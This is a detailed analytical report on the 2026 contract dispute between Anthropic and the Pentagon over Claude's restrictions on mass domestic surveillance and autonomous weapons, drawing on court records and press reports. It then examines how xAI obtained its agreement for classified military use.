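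A company that signed the clause could not count on the Pentagon's own rules to replace a usage policy, because the Pentagon could waive many of them. Hegseth told Michael, who was asking Anthropic to rely on the law, to set up and run a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with the power to waive requirements that do not come from statute, including rules on testing and certification. Hegseth also ordered the CDAO to bring all existing guidance on AI into line with the memorandum. He did not mention the directive on autonomous weapons, which requires a senior review, so it is uncertain whether the board could waive any of it.

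### The emails between Amodei and Michael

The two men's emails and draft contract terms, which became public in the summer of 2026, fill about 46 pages of the court record. The California court described the private negotiations as "staid and respectful", which is surprising given what officials were telling reporters at the time.

In January, after weeks of silence, Michael wrote that he hoped they were "closer to engaging with your revised POV", apparently expecting Anthropic to have changed its position, according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). Amodei repeated the two limits. On 15 January, six days after Hegseth's memorandum, he sent a detailed explanation of Anthropic's proposed guardrails. Michael considered them "just not workable" and told Anthropic that it had one more chance to agree with the Pentagon on "core principles".

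In another email, Michael mentioned "the threat environment" and asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its "principle of all lawful use cases". The government's lawyers later cited the email as evidence that the Pentagon had been losing trust in Anthropic during the talks. The judge pointed out that Michael was asking for Anthropic's trust and had said nothing about Anthropic being untrustworthy.

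The exchange shows how little room there was for a deal. The two sides traded drafts for three months, and each could give way on wording. But Anthropic wanted the contract to forbid two uses of Claude even if they were legal, while the Pentagon wanted it to allow any legal use. Only language vague enough for each side to read differently could have satisfied both, and it would have postponed the argument until someone wanted to use Claude for one of those two purposes.

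Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon take Claude off its systems if it preferred another supplier. The offer counts against the charge that Anthropic was trying to seize control of military decisions, since a company that wants a veto does not usually volunteer to leave. It was also a fairly safe offer. A senior official admitted to Axios that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult because the other companies' models were "just behind" for specialised government work, which gave Anthropic some bargaining power. Amodei was also under pressure from inside the company, where some engineers were uneasy about working for the Pentagon at all.

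Michael has also drawn scrutiny because financial disclosures show that he held stock in xAI, along with other AI investments. That is an uncomfortable fact about an official negotiating with one of xAI's competitors, but his demand can be explained without it. From 9 January he was carrying out Hegseth's written policy, and the Pentagon was making the same demand of all four companies.

### The raid that captured Maduro

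On 3 January 2026, US forces raided Venezuela and captured its leader, Nicolás Maduro. Scores of his guards and Venezuelan service members died. A person familiar with the raid told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the military had used Palantir's technology and Claude to prepare for it. Albergotti reported that Claude was also on the screens of officials monitoring the operation.

How much Claude contributed is unclear. Albergotti argued that it had played no meaningful role. He estimated from conversations with people at Palantir that language models usually make up 10% to 20% of the applications the company builds for customers, and are often used to make the software easier to use or to search through data.

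The quarrel was about a conversation after the raid. At one of Palantir and Anthropic's regular check-ins, an Anthropic official discussed the operation with a senior Palantir executive. A senior official told Axios that Anthropic asked whether the military had used Claude, in a way that implied "they might disapprove" because people had been shot. The Palantir executive was alarmed and told the Pentagon.

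Anthropic denied this. In Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026), a spokesperson said the company had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon, or with partners such as Palantir outside "routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

The denial does not rule out a conversation of some kind. An engineer or manager might ask where a product was running for technical reasons, and a listener who knew of Anthropic's reputation might hear disapproval. The official's account was also indirect, since the Palantir executive formed an impression and passed it to the Pentagon before the anonymous official described it to reporters. Neither the executive nor the official claimed that Anthropic had said it objected.

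The raid is almost certainly the operation in the court papers, the one Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned. The judge called the episode the "Operation Incident" and did not name Venezuela, but the details match. Neither side disputed that Amodei later told the Pentagon Anthropic had no objection to the use.

Michael also wrote in his March memo that the existing contract "clearly permitted" the use in question. If so, the raid did not test either of the two restrictions. Anthropic's spokesperson similarly said in February that the company's talks with the Pentagon about the restrictions had nothing to do with current operations.

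Some officials nevertheless told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Anthropic's enviable position at the Pentagon began to change after its response to the raid. That is unlikely to explain the whole dispute, because the Pentagon had made its demand in September and the argument over missiles came a month before the raid. Hegseth signed his memorandum six days after the raid, but work on it had probably already begun, since its tracking numbers end in "25", apparently for 2025.

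The raid made an abstract worry more concrete. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, reports how defence leaders realised that Anthropic had become indispensable and saw the risk of losing access to it. A military can reasonably worry about depending on a single supplier, whatever the Anthropic executive meant. But the usual remedy is to bring in a second supplier, which the Pentagon was already trying to do and which does not require punishing the first.

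### The threats of mid-February

Reports of Claude's role in the raid appeared on 13 February, and officials' language hardened over the next three days. A senior administration official first told Axios that the Pentagon would re-evaluate its partnership with Anthropic. On 14 February, Axios reported that the Pentagon was considering cutting the company off. "Everything's on the table," the official said, but acknowledged that the Pentagon would need an orderly way to replace it.

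Amodei and Michael were still emailing each other. Late on Sunday 15 February, Amodei replied to a message from Michael about a recent meeting and their next steps. He opened by thanking Michael and suggesting that "some of our intent may have gotten lost" in the exchange of legal language (Internal Tech Emails, *Anthropic and Dario Amodei*, 2026). Both men complained about the "noise" in the press, and Amodei was unhappy about statements from senior administration officials.

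The next day, Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* quoted a senior Pentagon official as saying that Hegseth was "close" to ending business with the company and designating it a supply-chain risk. This designation is a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems, and it lets the Pentagon exclude the supplier. Officials normally reserve it for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The official said that removing Claude would be very painful, and promised to make Anthropic "pay a price for forcing our hand like this".

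The contract was worth at most $200 million over two years. That is about $100 million a year, less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue of $14 billion, so losing it would have done little harm. The designation was a greater danger because it could affect Anthropic's other customers. A Pentagon official told Fox News that the department might require all its vendors and contractors to certify that they did not use any Anthropic models. Anthropic had recently said that eight of the ten largest US companies used Claude, and the Pentagon buys from a huge number of businesses. A company that sold to the military and used Claude to write software might have had to choose between Claude and its military sales.

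The officials' threat seems to have gone beyond what the law allows. The California court later found that the statute covers suppliers to certain sensitive systems and does not let the Pentagon make every contractor stop dealing with a company. It also found that the Pentagon had not identified any supply-chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March, so officials were talking to reporters about the label two weeks before Michael set out the grounds for it. The penalties remain in dispute, because the D.C. Circuit upheld a separate exclusion under another statute in September and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing.

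Some officials may have wanted the fight, which could explain the gap between the polite emails and the threats. A source familiar with the dynamics told Axios that senior defence officials had been frustrated with Anthropic for some time and "embraced the opportunity" for a public quarrel. Axios wrote that the hard line against Anthropic also "sets the tone" for the Pentagon's talks with OpenAI, Google and xAI, though no official is on record saying that this was the purpose. A senior official said the Pentagon was confident that all three would accept the "all lawful use" standard, but another source said much remained undecided.

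The threats cannot explain every company's acceptance of the clause. According to the same official, one of the other three companies had already agreed to it by 14 February, when Axios first reported that the Pentagon might cut Anthropic off. On 23 February, reports appeared that xAI had signed an agreement to put Grok on classified systems. At that point Amodei and Michael were still negotiating, and Hegseth had not yet given Anthropic a deadline.

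## The 24 February meeting, the ultimatum and the refusal

On 23 February, the day the xAI reports appeared, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Hegseth had summoned Amodei to the Pentagon for the next morning. A senior defence official said Anthropic knew this was "not a get-to-know-you meeting", and Axios learned that Hegseth would in effect present an ultimatum. Anthropic's spokesperson called the talks productive, while defence officials said they had made no progress and were close to collapse. The senior official blamed Amodei, saying that "with him, it's ideological".

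Anthropic later wrote in its complaint that Pentagon officials had confirmed the meeting's purpose was to intimidate the company, not to reach a resolution. The complaint cites the senior official's remarks to Axios, but these do not support so strong a claim. The official said only that the meeting would not be friendly and that Anthropic had to make up its mind, which is also consistent with using a deadline to get a deal.

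### The meeting

Hegseth brought much of the Pentagon's leadership. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* lists his deputy, Steve Feinberg, along with Michael, Parnell and the Pentagon's top lawyer, Earl Matthews. Michael Duffy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, also came, and his office had the job of putting the any-lawful-use clause into contracts. A week later, the holder of his post jointly recommended the penalties. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, accompanied Amodei.

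The first accounts came from anonymous sources and mostly described the mood. A senior defence official told Axios that the meeting was "not warm and fuzzy at all". Another source called it "cordial" and said nobody had raised their voice. Frenkel, Metz and Barnes report in *How talks between anthropic and the Defense Dept. fell apart* that the men showed little warmth and finished in less than an hour. These accounts are consistent with a meeting that was polite but cold.

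Heck's sworn account is more useful. She works for Anthropic, but six senior officials had been in the room and could have contradicted her. The government did not dispute her account, so the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as fact. According to Heck, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from that have never raised" such concerns, and that those vendors would never hold a veto over it. He did not say that Anthropic's models were unsafe, insecure or open to tampering.

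Hegseth exaggerated how many choices he had. Other companies had accepted the clause for unclassified work, and xAI had just signed for classified systems, but only Claude was in regular use there. Before the meeting, a defence official told Axios that the Pentagon was still talking to Anthropic because "we need them and we need them now". Hegseth's claim about concerns was also out of date two days after the meeting, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that the company would push for the same two limits, according to Fortune (2026).

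The remark also bears on whether Anthropic's refusal opened the way for xAI. xAI had already signed when Hegseth used the other suppliers as leverage at this meeting, two days before Anthropic's final refusal. The xAI agreement was therefore part of the pressure on Anthropic and could not have resulted from what Amodei said there, though Anthropic had been resisting the clause for months.

Hegseth also raised the claim that Anthropic had complained to Palantir about Claude's part in the Maduro raid. Amodei denied it, as the company's spokesperson had, and said the two restrictions had never stopped the Pentagon from doing its work. Hegseth essentially replied that no company would dictate the terms of military operations or object to individual uses.

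The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use the company’s AI tech* reports a fuller version of that argument, which a senior Pentagon official gave to the Associated Press. The official said that the military needs tools without built-in limits, that it issues only lawful orders, and that it, not Anthropic, would be responsible for using Claude legally. Amodei did not agree to drop either restriction.

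### The ultimatum

At the end of the meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" by late afternoon on Friday 27 February. The deadline was 5:00 p.m. according to the court, and 5:01 according to Parnell's public post and most news reports. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply-chain risk, and would also stop it from working with the Pentagon, its affiliates, or any other federal agency. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

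Officials also threatened to cancel Anthropic's contract. This was the least controversial penalty, since a customer may stop buying, and Amodei had already offered to help with the transition. The money mattered little to Anthropic, and cancelling the July 2025 agreement would not by itself have removed Claude from classified systems, because Claude had reached them through Palantir. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thought the Pentagon should have done nothing more. "The solution to that problem is to cancel the contract," he said in The Philadelphia Inquirer, calling the campaign against Anthropic "a whole other layer of escalation".

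But cancellation was a weak threat, because the Pentagon wanted to keep the product. The supply-chain risk designation gave the Pentagon more leverage, because Anthropic could also lose customers who had nothing to do with the dispute. Insiders later estimated in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that a lasting designation would cost Anthropic tens of billions of dollars in direct and indirect contracts over the coming years. This estimate is a guess about a fast-growing company's future, but even a small fraction of that amount would exceed the value of the Pentagon contract.

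### How the Defense Production Act works

The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, lets the president require a company to accept a contract needed for national defence and put that contract ahead of other work. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used the Act to increase the production of vaccines and ventilators.

Suppose a factory has promised its next three months of ventilators to private hospitals. An order under the act could require it to supply the government first, so the hospitals would have to wait, but the factory would go on making the same ventilators.

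Anthropic's case was different because the Pentagon already had Claude and was not waiting in a queue for it. The Pentagon wanted to change the terms of sale or the product itself, and officials seem to have had both in mind. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) cited people familiar with the meeting as saying that the act would let the Pentagon use the software even if the company did not agree. A senior official told Axios that the idea was to make Anthropic adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs, without any safeguards.

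The two restrictions were contractual, so Anthropic could have supplied the same Claude Gov without them and done no engineering. The legal question is whether a power to make a company accept a contract includes the power to set its terms. The government could argue that it must, because otherwise a company could escape any order by attaching conditions the government could not meet. Anthropic could answer that the act lets the government obtain goods a company already sells, and that it had never sold Claude for these two uses.

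An order to change the model would have been harder to defend. A defence consultant told Axios that the act can speed up the production of commercially available products, whereas Anthropic could say it was supplying custom software, already tailored to sensitive government work. The government might reply that Claude Gov is a version of a product Anthropic sells to the public. It could order the commercial Claude instead, but that model refuses more requests than Claude Gov, so it would be less useful to the Pentagon. To get what it wanted, the Pentagon would have to order Anthropic to train a new model, which is much less like requiring a company to fill the government's order first.

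Such an order would also have been impractical. Training a replacement takes time, and the Pentagon would have had to depend on engineers working against their will. It could have tested the new model, but it could not easily have told whether poor performance came from sabotage, reluctance or the ordinary difficulty of the job.

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that experts were split on whether the act could apply. Katie Sweeten, a former Justice Department liaison to the Pentagon, called its use "a literal nuclear option" and said companies should be very concerned. Other AI companies might have hesitated to offer the Pentagon their best models if it could take control of them after a disagreement. The Pentagon later dropped the threat, so no court had to decide whether it was lawful.

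### Whether the threats contradicted each other

Amodei called the last two threats "inherently contradictory", because one labelled Anthropic a security risk and the other labelled Claude essential to national security. Hegseth had presented them as alternatives, according to Heck. But after the meeting a senior Pentagon official told NBC News that Hegseth would carry out both if Anthropic did not "get on board". Anthropic quotes the NBC News report in its complaint.

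A product can be both essential and risky. A hospital that depends on one supplier for a drug but has serious doubts about the supplier's factory would probably keep buying the drug, inspect each batch and look for another source. The Pentagon's worry about depending on Claude was partly of this kind, so the two labels are not contradictory in themselves.

The remedies are harder to reconcile. A designation removes a supplier from sensitive systems, while the act would have forced Anthropic to keep supplying them. The Pentagon could have used the act to keep Claude running until it had a replacement, and then applied the designation. But the designation is meant for cases where an adversary might sabotage or subvert a system. If Hegseth believed that Anthropic might do this, he had little reason to order its engineers to build him a new model.

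Amodei's objection is therefore most persuasive as evidence of motive. The two threats are consistent with an effort to make refusal as damaging to Anthropic as possible, but not with any single honest assessment of the danger the company posed. In August the California court similarly found Hegseth's proposal to use the act inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage.

### Anthropic's refusal

The two sides kept trading drafts after the meeting. Anthropic said the Pentagon's new contract language had "made virtually no progress", according to O'Brien (2026). The company complained that the draft looked like a compromise but included "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". The Next Web reported that on 26 February, the day before the deadline, Amodei emailed Michael that the Pentagon's language seemed to "completely remove our redlines". He also noted that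 US law permits some domestic surveillance.

Parnell made the deadline public that day in a post on X. Amodei then published his statement. After listing the Pentagon's threats, he wrote that they "do not change our position: we cannot in good conscience accede to their request".

The rest of the statement was conciliatory. Amodei acknowledged that the Pentagon had the right to choose contractors who shared its vision, but he hoped it would reconsider. Anthropic's "strong preference" was to keep serving the military with the two safeguards. If the Pentagon wanted to leave, Anthropic would help it move to another provider without disrupting operations, and would keep its models available for as long as required on the terms it had proposed. A spokesperson said the company was not leaving the talks.

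Amodei also answered the charge of disloyalty before anyone in the government had formally made it. He wrote that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and had argued for strict chip export controls.

Michael responded that night by calling Amodei a liar with "a God-complex" who wanted "to try to personally control the US Military". His emails to Amodei had been civil, and he had another call with Anthropic's executives the next day. Frenkel and colleagues report that officials at intelligence agencies, including the CIA, which used Claude, privately urged both sides to make a deal.

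### The orders of 27 February

On Friday morning, Trump told Hegseth that he had prepared a social media post denouncing Anthropic and ordering the government to stop using its products. He published it at 3:47 p.m., 74 minutes before the deadline. Michael was on the phone with Anthropic's executives at the time, and the two sides kept talking.

Trump directed every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He wrote that if Anthropic was not helpful during that time, he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency" to force its cooperation, and the company would face serious civil and criminal penalties.

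Near the deadline, Michael asked to speak to Amodei. Anthropic's executives told him that Amodei was meeting his leadership team and needed more time. Michael had already worked out the framework of a deal with OpenAI, so he did not have to wait. According to Frenkel and colleagues, he had discussed it with Altman on Wednesday, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum. Their account suggests that the Pentagon was comfortable letting the talks fail because it had OpenAI, not xAI, as an alternative.

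Hegseth posted his own order at 5:14 p.m. He accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and directed the Pentagon to designate it a supply-chain risk. He wrote that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts. Hegseth also said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months while the Pentagon moved to "a better and more patriotic service".

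Neither man invoked the Defense Production Act, but both expected Anthropic to keep supplying the military, and Trump threatened to punish it if it was unhelpful. The orders therefore kept some of the act's compulsion without its legal difficulties. Amodei had offered a cooperative handover the day before, and the Pentagon needed one. The Wall Street Journal reported, in an article cited in Anthropic's complaint, that the military used the company's tools in a major air attack on Iran within hours of the orders.

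Civilian agencies also moved quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude that Friday, and the General Services Administration removed it from a platform that serves other agencies. State Department staff were told "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Treasury followed on Monday. Dozens of companies contacted Anthropic to ask what the orders meant for them, and some asked whether they could end their contracts.

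Anthropic said that evening, in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), that neither the Pentagon nor the White House had contacted it directly about the status of the negotiations. On 24 March, a government lawyer conceded in court that the Hegseth post had no legal effect, though the designation Hegseth had ordered did, according to S&P Global. By then, companies had spent 25 days deciding how to respond to the post.

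### The words that divided them

The best reporting on the last day comes from Frenkel and colleagues, who spoke to a dozen people familiar with the negotiations, from several companies and government agencies. People on both sides said only a few words about the surveillance of Americans remained in dispute.

One earlier obstacle was that the Pentagon had weakened its commitments in previous drafts with phrases such as "as appropriate", which would let it decide when to respect the limits. On Friday morning, Anthropic learned that Hegseth's team was apparently ready to remove those words, according to an Atlantic article summarised in The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*.

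By the afternoon, the dispute had narrowed to commercial data. Michael wanted Anthropic to allow the collection and analysis of unclassified data about Americans that the government could buy in bulk, such as location and web-browsing records. The Atlantic also listed questions typed into chatbots, Google searches and credit card transactions. Anthropic offered to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. In return, it wanted a legally binding promise that the Pentagon would not use Claude on the commercial data.

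Anthropic's offer makes sense as a distinction between two kinds of data. Congress has written rules, however loose, for surveillance under that act, but the government can buy commercial records without a warrant, as Amodei had noted in his statement the day before.

Amodei gave his staff much the same account in a memo that later leaked. He wrote that near the end of the talks, the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". According to The Decoder, he said the phrase "exactly matched this scenario we were most worried about" and that Anthropic found the request "very suspicious". The memo gives only Anthropic's side, and Amodei wrote it in anger, but it agrees with the account that Frenkel and colleagues compiled from many sources.

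A few words could change what the contract prohibited. Suppose it had said, "The Pentagon will not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, including analysis of bulk acquired data." This sentence is invented, apart from the phrase Amodei quoted. With that wording, an office would clearly break the contract if it bought location records for 5 million phones and had Claude identify the owners. Without "including analysis of bulk acquired data," the office's lawyers could argue that sorting through records anyone can buy is not surveillance.

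Michael's request suggests that the Pentagon's idea of mass surveillance left out most of what Anthropic feared. It does not prove that Parnell was lying when he denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans.

The Pentagon may have had a narrower use in mind. An investigator looking for one foreign spy near a military base might need to search a purchased dataset in which nearly all the phones belonged to Americans. A ban on analysing such data would block that search as well as the profiling of everyone in the dataset. The two sides could have tried to write a rule that allowed the search but forbade the profiling, for instance by limiting how many people an office could identify. The published accounts do not describe such an attempt.

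The autonomous weapons limit had also caused trouble earlier in the talks. One proposal was to keep Claude in the cloud and out of the weapons themselves. Anthropic briefly considered this and rejected it, according to The Decoder. A networked drone can receive instructions from the cloud, and the Pentagon is trying to move its cloud computing closer to the battlefield. If a model decides what the drone attacks, where the model runs makes little moral difference. By Friday afternoon, though, weapons no longer seem to have been the main obstacle.

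It is still uncertain how close the Pentagon was to accepting limits. When Hegseth announced the designation, he wrote that the Pentagon's position "has never wavered" and demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose". That is hard to reconcile with an offer to accept Anthropic's terms once one phrase was removed. Michael may have been willing to concede more than Hegseth was. Or the remaining limits may have been so close to its reading of existing law that the Pentagon would have given up nothing by accepting them.

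### The last attempt at agreement

Michael and Amodei resumed negotiations after the orders, while Michael was preparing the case against Anthropic. On 2 March he completed the memo that called the company an unacceptable national security threat. Hegseth formally made the designation the next day.

On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei again after reviewing Anthropic's latest draft with the Pentagon's lawyers. "I think we are very close here," he wrote. He seems to have attached revised wording, and he hoped it would work because he was "running out of time". At 8:48 that evening, Anthropic received two letters from Hegseth, dated 3 March, notifying it of designations under two statutes. In the two-page letter at issue in the California case, Hegseth did not explain what risk Anthropic posed.

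The California court found it hard to reconcile Michael's email with his description of Anthropic as a hostile company two days earlier. An official who believed that a supplier might sabotage military software would not normally hurry to sign a contract with it. Michael could have been bluffing to extract a last concession, but a simpler explanation for his remark about time is that he knew the designation was coming and may have hoped that an agreement would stop it or allow Hegseth to withdraw it. If so, he was treating the designation as a bargaining tool.

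Amodei's memo to his staff became public the same day. He had written it on 27 February, after OpenAI announced its agreement, and it called some of OpenAI's and the Pentagon's statements "straight up lies". Hegseth had already made the designation on 3 March, so the leak cannot have caused it. The leak may have helped to end the talks by giving officials a new reason to be angry with Amodei when the two sides were supposedly close.

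On 5 March, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) reported that Amodei had resumed negotiations. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei wrote that the two sides had been having "productive conversations" for several days about either a deal that kept the two restrictions or a smooth transition. Michael then posted on X that there was "no active" negotiation with Anthropic, though he had called a deal "very close" the day before. Both men could have been telling the truth if the talks continued until the letters arrived and then stopped.

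Anthropic sued on 9 March. That day, Michael called the lawsuit an "expected reaction", said it would not change the Pentagon's decision, and saw little chance of reviving the talks, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Official Sees Little Chance to Revive Anthropic AI Deal* (2026).

Later that month, Axios reported that many people at Anthropic and among Amodei's advisers still believed they had come very close to a deal and were pressing both sides to try again. A source familiar with Hegseth's thinking told Axios that there was nothing to discuss unless Anthropic agreed to allow any lawful use. If Hegseth held that view in early March, he would have had to abandon the policy he signed on 9 January to accept even a draft that satisfied both Michael and Amodei.

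## How xAI got its classified agreement, and how far the refusal explains it

xAI had already signed its agreement when Hegseth gave Anthropic its deadline on 24 February. It had been dealing with the Pentagon for at least seven months, and some of those dealings began before Anthropic's dispute did. Press accounts still tended to link the agreement to the dispute. Abdullahi (2026), in *Elon Musk’s xAI Signs Deal to Bring Grok Into Classified Military Systems*, wrote that xAI's rise came "at the direct expense of Anthropic". The subheading of Engadget's *The US military will reportedly use Elon Musk's Grok AI* placed the signing "after Anthropic refused". Whether the refusal explains the agreement depends largely on what xAI and the Pentagon had planned before Anthropic's talks broke down.

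### A late addition to the 2025 awards

xAI's award of 14 July 2025 had the same $200 million ceiling as those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The company also put its products on sale to the rest of the government, and said "every federal government department, agency, or office" could now use its models, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025).

xAI was an unexpected choice. A former Pentagon contracting official said its contract "came out of nowhere" when other companies had been under consideration for months, as the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) noted that September. Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, also cited reports that the Pentagon had not considered xAI for such work before March 2025, according to *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags* (2025), an article on her office's website. Musk was then a special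 government employee in the Trump administration, with access to sensitive contracting data. Warren asked whether the Pentagon had given him undue consideration.

That was a reasonable question, but nobody has shown that Musk influenced the award. By July he had fallen out publicly with Trump over the president's spending bill, which makes simple favouritism a less obvious explanation. The award was also surprising because, less than a week earlier, Grok had made news by posting antisemitic messages on X and calling itself "MechaHitler".

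The scope of the award matters for judging how far the refusal explains xAI's agreement. The CDAO said it wanted to use the four companies' technology in its "warfighting domain" and in intelligence, as well as in business systems. The Intercept later obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents through a lawsuit. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that all four companies had agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making".

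Warfighting and intelligence work runs on classified networks, so the Pentagon probably expected in July 2025 to move all four companies' models onto them if the prototypes worked. Anthropic says the Pentagon first demanded "all lawful uses" in September. The July award is the clearest evidence that the Pentagon was interested in Grok before Anthropic refused.

### GenAI.mil and the speech at SpaceX

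In December 2025, soon after GenAI.mil opened, the Pentagon signed an agreement to add Grok to the platform. It announced that Grok would arrive in early 2026 and that staff could use it with controlled unclassified information and would get "real-time global insights" from X.

xAI promised more than that. In *Supporting the DOW's mission with AI* (2025), published on 22 December, the company described an "ongoing, long-term partnership" through which it would supply models "to support classified operational workloads". It was thus advertising classified work two months before the reported signing. It gave no date for the models, and a press release can describe hopes as well as contracts. But xAI would have had little reason to invent such a plan in a statement that its customer was certain to read.

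Three weeks later, on 12 January, Hegseth said at SpaceX's headquarters in Starbase, Texas, that Grok would join GenAI.mil and "go live later this month" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). He thanked Musk and his team, then said that "very soon" the Pentagon would have "the world's leading AI models on every unclassified and classified network".

Hegseth announced Grok only for GenAI.mil, which is unclassified. He didn't name any model when he made the broader promise about classified networks, but he made it immediately after thanking Musk, and the audience would naturally have assumed that Grok was included.

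The speech came days after Grok drew a global outcry for generating sexualised images of people without their consent, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026). The outcry gave the Pentagon a reason to postpone the announcement, and its decision to go ahead suggests that it was keen to work with xAI.

Grok reached GenAI.mil on 31 August, seven months after its January target. In March, Parnell was still looking forward to adding it "in the very near future", in a statement that the website Attack of the Fanboy quoted. He called xAI one of America's "national champion" AI companies and complained of "media spin" about Grok.

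The delay makes it hard to know what Axios meant in February when it reported that Grok was available on the military's unclassified systems. The Pentagon had other ways of giving staff access to commercial models, including an Army workspace and tools inside its data platforms. Some offices may have used Grok through these, or in prototypes under the July award. But most Pentagon staff had probably never used Grok at work when xAI signed its agreement for classified systems.

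Grok's place on GenAI.mil did not depend on Claude's absence. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that when the platform opened in December, officials said Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would all soon follow Gemini onto it.

### From acceptance to signature

On 14 February, a senior administration official told Axios that one of Anthropic's three rivals had accepted "all lawful purposes" for both classified and unclassified work, and that the other two were showing more flexibility than Anthropic. On 19 February, Axios reported that the company that had accepted had told the Pentagon it was "ok with 'all lawful use' at any classification level", and a source identified it as xAI.

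xAI could have accepted at any time before 14 February. The company did not respond to Axios' requests for comment, so its reasons are not on record. But Musk had criticised Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" for their approaches to safety, and was unlikely to want a list of forbidden uses like Anthropic's.

xAI had also shown more interest than its rivals in military autonomy. The Pentagon was running a contest for autonomous drone software, and Axios reported that xAI was the only frontier lab making a full bid. OpenAI took a limited part. It offered to translate voice commands into digital instructions, but not to work on drone control, weapon integration or target selection.

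xAI's bid suggests that the company would have accepted the Pentagon's clause without much persuasion, because it was already seeking work close to what Anthropic wanted the contract to ban. The bid does not show that xAI wanted to build the fully autonomous weapons Anthropic had ruled out, since an autonomous drone can fly itself while a person decides whether to attack.

The New York Times reported on 23 February that xAI had signed an agreement for classified use. A defence official confirmed the agreement the same day in Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems*. Axios did not say when xAI signed, which may have been some days earlier. xAI again did not respond.

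### What is public about the terms

Very little of the agreement is public. An unnamed official said that it allows the military to use Grok on classified systems. Four days earlier, Axios had quoted an unnamed source as saying that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard.

The Pentagon has not published the agreement's text or value, or said what it may use Grok for or what safeguards apply. On 15 March, Warren (2026) asked Hegseth for a copy of the agreement and the Pentagon's communications with Musk and xAI about it. She also asked what testing the Pentagon had done, and how it would prevent Grok from leaking secrets or contributing to mistaken targeting decisions. Three weeks after the news broke, she still described the agreement as "reportedly reached".

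Her questions apparently produced little information. In a letter of 6 July, Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had disclosed nothing about its classified AI contracts except that they allowed "lawful operational use". This time she asked how xAI's February terms differed from those the Pentagon had since agreed with a larger group of companies. She wanted an answer by 20 July, but none appears to be public.

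The Intercept's lawsuit has not provided the missing information. By September the government had released a contract for OpenAI's classified work, but Biddle was still waiting for the equivalent documents for xAI and the other companies.

xAI's classified agreement may be an amendment to its 2025 award. OpenAI amended an existing contract, and so did Google when it agreed to classified work in April, a spokesperson said in Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). If xAI did the same, the agreement might have no separate price, and the Pentagon could pay for classified work under the award's $200 million ceiling.

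Biddle also found that OpenAI's amendment had a section on "System Oversight", which the government had redacted in full, and that none of the released papers on xAI or Google had one. This doesn't show that xAI agreed to less oversight than OpenAI, because the government had not released xAI's classified agreement, where such a section would most likely be.

For the same reason, nobody outside the government and xAI can say that the company signed without safeguards. A contract can allow every lawful use and still specify where the model will run or who will check its performance. OpenAI's amendment, for example, lets the company place its engineers alongside military users. The reports do suggest that xAI's contract lacks what Anthropic wanted, a ban on some uses that the law permits.

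### xAI inside SpaceX

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, announced its acquisition of xAI on 2 February 2026, three weeks before the reports of the classified agreement, but those reports still named xAI as the signatory. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their AI on classified networks and listed SpaceX as one of them, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. When Grok finally joined GenAI.mil in August, the Pentagon called it "Starshield AI's Grok for Government", MeriTalk reported. Starshield is SpaceX's brand for government customers.

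The name changes make it harder to tell whether the May agreement with SpaceX replaced the one xAI signed in February, added to it, or was simply the first official announcement of it. The Pentagon's phrase for the May agreements, "lawful operational use", is close to the standard xAI had reportedly accepted, and is the closest thing to official confirmation of the February terms.

xAI's merger with SpaceX probably helped Grok's prospects at the Pentagon. Musk founded xAI only in 2023, whereas SpaceX has launched military satellites for years and is used to classified work. But the Pentagon now depends on one company for many of its launches and for one of its classified AI models, which is awkward given its alarm at depending on Anthropic.

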